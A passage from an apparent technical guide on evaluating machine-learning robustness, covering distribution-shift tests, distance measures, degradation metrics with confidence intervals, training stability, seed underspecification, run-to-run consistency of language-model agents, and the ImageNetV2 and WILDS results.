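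But a split by date tests a model on only one later period. If nothing unusual happened in 2023, the test is nominal even though every case in it is new. If a recession began that year, the test covers only that recession. The season can also affect the result. A model trained on traffic from January to September and tested on October to December faces both a later period and a different part of the year, so its score mixes the effects of time and season.

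Developers can extend this kind of test after release. ISO's draft requires operators to regularly collect data from actual use, apply the same thresholds as before release, and check more often when the risk is higher.

### Sweeping physical parameters

If a few measurable quantities describe the conditions, developers can test the model on a grid of their values. For a braking controller, they might simulate every combination of ten road friction values, ten speeds and ten vehicle weights, including some values outside the training range. The results from these 1,000 combinations show roughly where performance becomes unacceptable.

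In *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026) ran this type of test on neural operators, networks that replace slow physical simulations. Theirs predict how two soft magnetic structures deform. They moved the material's stiffness and the mechanical load outside the training range but kept the range of magnetic fields the same. They compared each prediction with a detailed simulation, so noisy sensors and wrong labels could not affect the result. Both networks lost substantial accuracy.

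The grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters give a million combinations, and a narrow region of failure can still fall between the grid points. The results also depend on what the simulator models. If it does not model ice on the brakes, no combination of friction, speed and weight will show how the controller performs when the brakes are icy.

An average over the whole grid is also hard to interpret, because it weights rare and common combinations equally. The map is more useful, especially if the developers later learn how often each condition occurs.

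Tests of learned controllers also have to state which part of the system changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five possibilities in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*: the starting situation, what the controller observes, how its actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward that defines success. They found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which part changed, and that no method was best for every type of change. A robot that copes with a slippery floor may therefore fail with a dirty camera. None of the published studies they mapped tested a change in the observations or in how actions were carried out.

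### Checking that the test lies outside the training data

A test's name doesn't guarantee that its cases are unfamiliar, as ImageNet-C shows. For inputs that consist of a few numbers, developers can start with the training range. If parameter j ran from l_j to u_j in training, the distance of a test value x_j outside that range, as a fraction of its width, is

d_j = max(0, l_j − x_j, x_j − u_j) / (u_j − l_j).

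With training altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet, a take-off at −1,000 feet lies outside by 1,000/15,000, or about 7% of the range.

This check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the inputs vary together:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose that two sensor readings, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1.5, 1.5) then has a distance of 1.5. The pair (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7, although each reading is as ordinary as before. A developer who looked at one reading at a time would treat the two pairs alike.

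A training set can also have gaps in the middle, which neither formula reveals. Developers can look for them by measuring the distance from each off-nominal case to the nearest training example and comparing these distances with those for nominal test cases. If 99% of nominal cases have a training example within a distance of 0.2, and most off-nominal cases have none within 0.9, the two sets clearly differ.

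Distances between raw pixels mean little for images, since moving a picture sideways by a few pixels changes most of the values. Researchers usually pass the images through a network and compare the features that it computes. Li and colleagues checked LAION-C with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which treats the features of each image collection as a normal distribution and measures how far apart the two distributions are:

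FID = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + Tr( Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^½ ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in each collection, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical collections have an FID of 0. The FID was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

These figures support the claim that LAION-C is further from web images, but no particular FID marks the start of "out-of-distribution". Both benchmarks are made from ImageNet photographs, so part of each figure probably comes from differences between ImageNet and LAION rather than from the distortions. Because the FID compares whole collections, it can't be used to identify which test images closely resemble training images.

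### Separating difficulty from shift

Models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, which Li and colleagues took as another sign that LAION-C is further from the models' training data. This is weak evidence on its own, because a test can be hard for other reasons. For example, no model can identify the object in a completely black photograph, whatever it was trained on.

*WILDS* explains the problem with a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs of fields. It trains on European fields and is tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model that had trained there would make more mistakes. Let a(p→q) be the accuracy of a model trained on distribution p and tested on q. The usual drop then splits into two parts:

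a(p→p) − a(p→q) = [a(p→p) − a(q→q)] + [a(q→q) − a(p→q)].

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of the shift. Suppose the European model scores 80% in Europe and 60% in North America, while a model trained on North American fields scores 70% there. The shift accounts for only 10 points of the 20-point drop, and the other 10 would remain even if the developers had trained on local data.

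For a fair comparison, the two models need equally large training sets, but there are rarely enough labelled examples from the new conditions. *WILDS* therefore often replaces part of the original training set with examples from the test distribution and tests the resulting model on separate cases from that distribution. This can understate what a model trained only on the test distribution would achieve, because the mixed model has to fit both distributions. In the data sets that allowed this comparison, the mixed model still performed clearly better than the original model, so the difficulty of the test cases alone did not explain the drops in performance.

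The usual comparison is between the off-nominal test and a nominal test drawn from the training distribution, and it is safe only when there is good reason to think the two sets are equally hard. The wildlife cameras meet this condition because *WILDS* randomly divides a large number of them between training and test. Another common baseline reshuffles all the data into random training and test sets, but it doesn't keep the test cases the same either.

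Li and colleagues ran a similar check on LAION-C. They took a large vision model that scored 99.8% on undistorted images from the 16 classes and trained it further on about 336,000 images with the six distortions. The last column of the table gives the share of the original loss that this training recovered, calculated from their results.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the loss recovered |
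|---|---|---|---|
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | 90% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | 83% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 72% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% | 57% |

Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity, not missing information. This is least clear for the patches, where 43% of the loss remained after retraining, perhaps because they sometimes hide the object completely. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relied on cues that people would not use. The result shows that the images still contain enough information to classify most of them, but not that a model could reasonably be expected to do so without training on such images.

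Human accuracy is another check on a test set's difficulty. Taori and colleagues used test sets whose labels humans had carefully reviewed, and they cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This makes it less likely that a model's lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 is due to harder images. The check works less well for LAION-C, where the best models beat the best person by a wide margin on three of the six distortions.

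### Scoring the loss

Suppose two models are evaluated on the same nominal and off-nominal tests. Model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 76%, and model B's from 90% to 78%. If a₁ is nominal accuracy and a₂ is off-nominal accuracy, the simplest measures of degradation are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | a₁ − a₂ | 19 points | 12 points |
| Relative drop | (a₁ − a₂) / a₁ | 20.0% | 13.3% |
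| Growth in error | (1 − a₂) / (1 − a₁) | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |

B does better on all three measures here, but the measures can rank models differently. A model that falls from 99% to 97% accuracy loses only 2 points but makes three times as many mistakes. One that falls from 60% to 50% loses 10 points, but its errors grow by only a quarter. The growth in error makes very accurate models look fragile, while the absolute drop makes models that had little accuracy to lose look better.

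None of these measures shows which model to use. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses less, but the second is better on both tests.

The choice between A and B depends on how often conditions are off-nominal. If a share w of all cases is off-nominal, overall accuracy is (95 − 19w)% for A and (90 − 12w)% for B. B is more accurate in off-nominal conditions, but it is more accurate overall only when w is above 5/7, or about 71%. When w is 10%, A's overall accuracy is 93.1% and B's is 88.8%.

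This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If an off-nominal mistake does k times as much harm as a nominal one, the expected harm is proportional to 5(1 − w) + 24kw for A and 10(1 − w) + 22kw for B. These are equal when w = 5/(5 + 2k). With k = 10, B is the better choice when more than 20% of cases are off-nominal, and with k = 100, that threshold falls to about 2.4%.

Developers seldom know w precisely. For benchmarks of safety-critical systems, the National Academies recommend dividing a task into scenarios and estimating the harm that could result in each. Developers should then aim to keep the risk, which is probability times harm, below a set limit across a range of scenario probabilities. For the two models, this means comparing expected harm at every plausible value of w.

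Worst-group accuracy avoids the need for probabilities by scoring a model on the group where it does worst:

a_worst = min_g a_g.

A model can have high average accuracy but perform poorly on some groups. On the *WILDS* data set of online comments, a standard model was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% of the time in its worst group. However, the lowest group accuracy is sensitive to chance when the groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of 100 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting more cases for each group or by identifying the worst group on one set of data and scoring it on another.

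### Allowing for nominal accuracy

Better models usually do better on both tests, so Taori and colleagues ask whether a model does better off-nominally than its nominal accuracy would predict. They fit a curve β to the results of standard models, which gives the expected off-nominal accuracy for any nominal accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the curve:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁).

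To calculate effective robustness, researchers convert each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), and fit a straight line to the results of a set of standard models. If those models' off-nominal log-odds are always 1.25 lower than their nominal ones, the line predicts an off-nominal accuracy of 84.5% for model A, whose nominal accuracy is 95%, and 72.1% for model B, whose nominal accuracy is 90%. Model A's off-nominal accuracy is 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 84.5, or −8.5 points, while model B's is about +6 points.

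Effective robustness, ρ, depends on the reference models used to fit the curve. A different set of reference models, or a range of accuracies with few models, can change ρ even when the evaluated model's own test results stay the same. Reports of effective robustness should therefore name the reference models.

A model can also have high effective robustness simply because its nominal accuracy is poor. When researchers modify a model f to get f′, Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate the relative robustness, the change in off-nominal accuracy itself:

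τ = a₂(f′) − a₂(f).

If B is a modified version of A, then τ is 78 − 76, or 2 points. Taori and colleagues consider a modification useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. Both are positive for B, but B is 5 points less accurate than A in ordinary conditions.

### How precise is a measured drop?

Taori and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, around each accuracy. The drop needs an interval of its own, because it combines the chance errors of two scores. If the nominal test has n₁ cases and the off-nominal test n₂, all independent, an approximate 95% interval is

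(a₁ − a₂) ± 1.96 √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ ).

With 10,000 nominal and 500 off-nominal cases, model A's drop is 19 ± 3.8 points and model B's is 12 ± 3.7. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of off-nominal cases, so adding nominal cases would hardly reduce it.

The interval matters when a drop decides whether a model is acceptable. Under ISO's draft, developers set a threshold in advance, and a model counts as robust if its measured drop is below that threshold. With a threshold of 15 points, model A fails and model B passes. But B's interval runs from 8.3 to 15.7 points, so the test has not shown with 95% confidence that B's true drop is below the threshold.

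If each off-nominal case is an altered copy of a nominal one, developers should use the pairs. Let b be the share of pairs in which the model is right on the nominal version and wrong on the altered one, and c the share in which the reverse happens. The drop is b − c, and the interval for n pairs is

(b − c) ± 1.96 √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ).

If b is 20% and c is 1% for model A on 500 pairs, the margin of error is 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 points for two unrelated sets of 500.

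Pairing often helps more when developers compare two models on the same off-nominal cases. B's 2-point lead over A in off-nominal accuracy has a margin of 5.2 points if their mistakes are unrelated. If only B is right on 7% of the 500 cases and only A on 5%, the same formula gives a margin of 3.0 points. That is still too wide to establish that B is more accurate off-nominally, and reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,150 cases. The test does show that B loses less accuracy than A, because the 7-point difference between their drops exceeds its margin of 5.3 points even without pairing.

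These formulas assume independent cases. When many cases come from the same flight or patient, developers can use the bootstrap instead. They draw whole flights or patients at random with replacement, recalculate the drop, repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

The number of hospitals matters more than the number of images for a claim about new hospitals. Suppose a developer holds out each of five hospitals in turn and finds drops of 4, 9, 12, 15 and 30 points. The mean is 14 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a mean of five values runs from about 2 to 26. A thousand more X-rays from each hospital would barely narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between hospitals.

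## How is stability measured?

Retraining a model on almost the same data produces a somewhat different model, and a fixed model can give different answers to two almost identical inputs. Accuracy can miss both kinds of change because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out in the average.

### How much one training example matters

Theorists study the stability of training by removing one example and asking how far the loss can move. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the strictest version, uniform stability. Let f_S be the model that an algorithm learns from a training set S of n examples, and f_{S∖i} the model that it learns without example i. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if

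|L(y, f_S(x)) − L(y, f_{S∖i}(x))| ≤ γ

for every training set of that size, every i and every case (x, y). Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

R(f_S) ≤ R̂(f_S) + 2γ + (4nγ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where R̂(f_S) is the training error and M is the largest possible loss.

The term 2γ corrects for measuring the training error on the same examples used to fit the model. Replacing one of these examples with a new one changes the model's loss on the replaced example by at most 2γ, so the training error is on average at most 2γ too low. The last term allows for an unlucky training set. Its M part is the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a fixed model. Its 4nγ part accounts for the model's dependence on the data, since each of the n examples can change the gap between true and training error by up to 4γ through its effect on the model.

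Because of the factor n, γ has to shrink about as fast as 1/n for the bound to tighten at the same rate as Hoeffding's. With M = 1, 95% confidence and γ = 1/n, the bound allows a gap of 6.1 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.6 points with a million. If γ is 1/√n, it allows about 490 points in both cases, which guarantees nothing. According to *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), γ is 1/√n or larger in many common settings. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, removed most of the extra √n factor, which relaxes the requirement on γ.

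Algorithms that penalise complicated functions can meet the strict condition. A support vector machine, for example, is a classifier that adds a penalty of strength λ to its training loss. Its γ is at most κ²/(2λn), where κ depends on how the inputs are scaled. With κ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the allowance is 3.7 points at λ = 1 but about 247 points at λ = 0.01. A strong penalty also leaves more training error, so the sum of training error and allowance is not always lower. Bousquet and Elisseeff say their method does not suit algorithms that only minimise the training error, so it is of little direct use for a large network that fits nearly all its examples.

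Under the 0-or-1 loss, γ can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function. Classifiers are therefore analysed with a loss that changes gradually near the decision boundary. The model that calls every X-ray healthy has γ = 0. If 5% of its 10,000 training images show pneumonia, the bound limits its true error to 6.2%, but an epidemic can still raise its error to 30%. Like the VC and PAC-Bayes bounds, this one covers only the training distribution, and γ measures the effect of removing one training example, not the effect of a change in distribution.

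### Models that differ only in their random seed

The result of training a network also depends on the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the parameters' starting values. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The nominal test doesn't distinguish between these models, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

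They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took one larger network, BiT, pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
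|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

If the 50 pixelation scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst ResNets are about 11 points apart, although their ImageNet scores are nearly the same. Choosing the model with the best ImageNet score would not have helped much, since every correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these corruptions had a 95% confidence interval that included zero. However, the seed hardly affected accuracy on the brightness corruption, and accuracy on ObjectNet varied only a little, though more than chance would explain.

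D'Amour and colleagues show the cause with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of b − 1/D, where b is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If the early data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day, b = 0.3 with D = 10 and b = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit perfectly. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Because the early data fit both equally well, the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

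Underspecification is a different problem from the X-ray model's reliance on clinicians' notes. Those notes improve the score on the training distribution, so every well-trained copy should learn to use them and fail in the same way when they are missing. Underspecification makes copies fail differently, and some may still work.

The medical results are similar but rest on less data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Scores varied more between copies on these 287 images than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample does not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). In a similar test of a skin-disease classifier, most of the variation within skin types was consistent with chance. D'Amour and colleagues also replicated earlier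 reports that language models retrained with new seeds differ widely on stress tests of logical inference, and found that the seed used in the initial training on raw text also affects the results.

Checking for underspecification requires training the model several times. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, ten runs give an estimate of their standard deviation with a standard error of about 24% of its value, and fifty runs reduce this to about 10%.

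### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two retrained classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. Suppose each sorts the same 1,000 cases into two classes with 90% accuracy, so each makes 100 mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every case. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 200 cases. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they disagree on about 180. A hospital that replaced one model with the other could therefore see no change in accuracy even though 200 patients got a different answer, including 100 whose answer changed from right to wrong.

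Developers measure stability under retraining by finding the share of inputs on which two retrained models disagree, then averaging it over all pairs. In the 2020 study, pairs of ResNets disagreed on an average of 16.0% of ImageNet images. Each model misclassifies 24.1% of the images, so disagreement could have reached 48.2%. At the observed rate, each model in an average pair must also misclassify at least two thirds of the images the other gets wrong. The ResNets disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes. The BiT models disagreed less, on 25.3% of ObjectNet images and 9.4% of the matching ImageNet images, but they had a common starting point.

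### Small changes to one input

For a trained model f, the simplest measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a small change to the input alters the predicted class:

F = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(x_i) ≠ f(x_i′) ],

where x_i′ is the altered version of x_i, and 1[·] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Calculating it takes no correct answers. It can also expose changes that accuracy hides. If noise turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy does not change at all, but the flip rate is at least 20%.

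A flip rate depends on which alterations the developer tries. Even if thousands of random alterations to an image leave the model's answer unchanged, someone who searches for an alteration that changes it may still find one.

Lipschitz constants limit the effect of every alteration up to a given size. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

so K is the steepest slope anywhere. For a classifier, the useful choice of g is the lead of the top class's score over the runner-up's. If the lead is 0.6 and K is 3, no alteration smaller than 0.6/3 = 0.2 can change the class. K means little without the lead. Multiplying all the scores by 10 makes K ten times larger and leaves every answer the same.

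The Euclidean distance is also easy to misread. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.2, spread evenly over them, changes each by about 0.0005, much less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee therefore covers changes spread across the whole picture only if they are invisible.

K is hard to calculate for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe upper limit, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which reduces the guaranteed distance in the example to 0.0006. The true constant is often far lower, because no input change is amplified by the maximum amount in every layer. Engineers can get a more useful figure by calculating the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope in a small region around the input. The slope at the input alone is easy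 to compute, but it describes only infinitely small changes.

### What a proof around one input establishes

Formal verification tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Suppose a very small network computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and classifies an input as pneumonia when z is positive. The inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 give z = 1.4. If each input can move by up to 0.1, then 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and 3x₂ between 0.3 and 0.9, so z lies between 0.9 and 1.9. Because z stays positive, the class is the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

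A verifier can carry such ranges through a network layer by layer, but they become too wide. For example, if a later layer subtracted z from itself, the result would always be 0, but the ranges would give anything from −1 to 1. This method therefore fails to prove many true claims, though it never certifies a false one. Exact methods determine whether a claim is true by also searching through the on/off combinations of the units that could be in either state. Each such unit can double the number of combinations, so 30 of them can give about a billion.

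A proof of this kind covers one input, one set of alterations and one version of the network, so developers often report the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds. The proof does not cover real fog unless the engineers can describe fog as a set of alterations, and it does not show that the network's answer is correct.

### When the output should change

A constant output has a flip rate of 0, a Lipschitz constant of 0 and a proof around every input. A useful classifier can't have all of these, because it has to change its answer somewhere. If an alarm should sound below 100 knots, its output must differ between 99.9 and 100.1 knots, however small the difference looks to a stability test. (Whether a controller settles down when its outputs affect its later inputs is a different question, about the whole closed loop.)

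A stability test needs alterations that should not change the correct answer, and someone who knows the task has to choose them. Developers can also include pairs of inputs whose answers should differ, such as X-rays taken before and after a tumour appears. A good model might change its answer on 2% of the pairs that should agree and 97% of the pairs that should differ. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on both, and the second score reveals the problem.

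### Repeated runs of language models and agents

Language models add another source of variation, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It normally chooses each word partly at random. Setting its temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 makes it choose the most probable word every time. Small differences remain even then, for example because a busy server groups requests differently, which changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers.

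These differences can build up in an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The other consists of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but ran reasoning models, which don't offer that setting, with their makers' defaults.

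They define outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded on task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The scale does not start at 0 in practice. An agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average with five runs.

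On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. A score of 0.84 means that between 17% and 25% of the tasks had mixed outcomes, and 0.58 means that between 44% and 66% did. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, and the least accurate, at 12.9%, both scored 0.84, so the least accurate must have failed most of its tasks every time. A developer could plan around such consistent failures, but would still need a different agent for those tasks.

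A system can get nearly the same total score on every run while succeeding at different tasks. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a question-answering system at temperature 0, whose totals stayed within 13 questions out of 1,540. Two of the runs answered 1,200 and 1,199 questions correctly, so their results could have differed on as few as one question or as many as 681. *ORAgentBench* (2026) does give results by task, for three runs of an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent's pass rates varied only modestly between runs, but it solved 47 of the 107 tasks at least once and only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times.

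Recent frontier models also vary between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out and rebuild a circuit by experimenting on its pins. GPT-6-Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks in both of two runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6, and each model's two scores on a task differed by about 16 points on average. Guidance on the circuit's function reduced this gap to 11.0 points for GPT-6-Astra and 7.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps only because they scored close to zero both times.

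Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied their order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that the sequence of tools was more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 (1 means identical), than the details agents passed to the tools, at 0.69. The tasks and measures differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Agents with a steady sequence of tools were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others, while variation in the details had no clear link to success. This doesn't show that a steady sequence causes success, since hard tasks could produce both varied sequences and wrong answers.

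### Reworded prompts and changed formats

To test how agents handle rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On GAIA it ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. One agent with an accuracy of 68.5% scored 0.77, so rewording lowered its accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while another with 73.3% scored 0.96. The test relies on GPT-4o to preserve the meaning of each task. If a new version left out a necessary detail, the test would wrongly count the agent's failure as sensitivity to rewording.

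Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of the data that agents received, for example by renaming fields and writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Most agents coped well with this and with simulated tool failures, but the researchers warn that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in use. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports an accuracy of 60.3% for that model on the airline tasks, with ratios of 0.87 for rewording and 0.89 for changed formats, which correspond to losses of about 8 and 6 points. A loss of 8 points is only two of the 26 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

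These ratios compare averages, so they can hide changes in individual outcomes. An agent that solved ten tasks in their original wording and ten different ones after rewording would score 1. A weak agent can also score highly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a prompt robustness of 1.00 on the airline tasks, with an accuracy of 20.5%. Reporting the flip rate next to the ratio would show how many individual outcomes changed.

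Over the study's 24 months of model releases, up to May 2026, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues used one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, and other set-ups could give different results. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A program that tests software should do the same thing each time, but someone brainstorming with a model wants new ideas from every run.

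## How much do image, medical and weather models lose outside their training conditions?

Published losses range from a few percentage points to more than thirty. The meaning of such a figure depends on how the researchers built the test, as a disagreement over ImageNet shows.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Developers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures to test whether the classifiers would score as well on them. Their set, ImageNetV2, used photographs from Flickr, which had also supplied the original images, and included only those uploaded in a similar period.

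They also repeated the original method of checking labels. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at 48 candidate pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given class, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A low value suggests that the object is hard to recognise or that the label is wrong. The researchers chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had 10,000 pictures.

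Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

Chance can't explain this loss, because the 95% margin for 10,000 pictures is at most about 1 percentage point. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues had expected that developers might have fitted their models to the old test pictures by trying many designs on them, but then the newest models, which came after the most trials, should have lost the most. The result does not exclude a milder form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

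The researchers then built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. The table shows the average change from the original test set, which had a selection frequency of 0.71.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
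| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have hand-checked labels, but accuracy varies by 14 points between them. This is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar models. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble with slightly harder pictures. That conclusion is puzzling because the matched set had almost the same selection frequency as the original and should have been about equally hard.

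### Why the matched pictures were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture, so in a pool with many doubtful pictures, some will get a high score by luck.

Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear picture, 60% would select a doubtful one, and eight out of ten workers selected a particular picture. If the picture comes from ImageNet and 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, it has an 87% probability of being clear and an expected true selection frequency of 86%. If it comes from the Flickr candidates and only 30% of those are clear, the figures are 41% and 72%. Matching pictures by their votes therefore pairs easier ImageNet pictures with harder Flickr ones.

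Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set was harder. They had also screened their workers more strictly than Recht and colleagues, which probably raised both figures. To rule out the stricter screening as the cause of the gap, they returned to the votes from 2019. They matched pictures using five votes each and kept the remaining votes as a check. The votes used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points. Using fewer votes also increased the apparent loss of accuracy, from 12 points with ten votes per picture to 14 with five, as one would expect if noise were responsible.

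They next estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its pictures had the selection frequencies of the original set:

a_adj = ∫ a₂(s) p₁(s) ds,

where a₂(s) is the accuracy on new pictures with a true selection frequency of s, and p₁(s) is the distribution of s in the original set. Taking the 40 votes at face value reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still noisy, and a standard statistical correction for this brought the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller model of the noise gave 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

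On this last estimate, harder pictures account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, so most of the drop is due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The other 3.6 points could come from other differences between the two sets or from overfitting to the original one. Whatever the cause of the drop, a model that scores 72% on ImageNetV2 still gets 28% of those pictures wrong.

This result and the experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets can both be true, because a careful person can recognise an object that a hurried worker would pass over.

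### New hospitals, cameras and years

The shifts in *WILDS* are larger because its test data come from places or times that the training data do not cover. Three of its ten data sets illustrate the losses. In Camelyon17, a model classifies small images of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. In iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model assigns satellite images to 62 types of building or land use.

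| Data set | Training data | Off-nominal test | Measure | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Three hospitals | Another hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Over 200 cameras | Other cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 onwards | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's identifications that are right, with recall (R), the share of the animals it finds: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A rare species counts as much as a common one, which suits conservation work but makes the score depend on species with few photographs.

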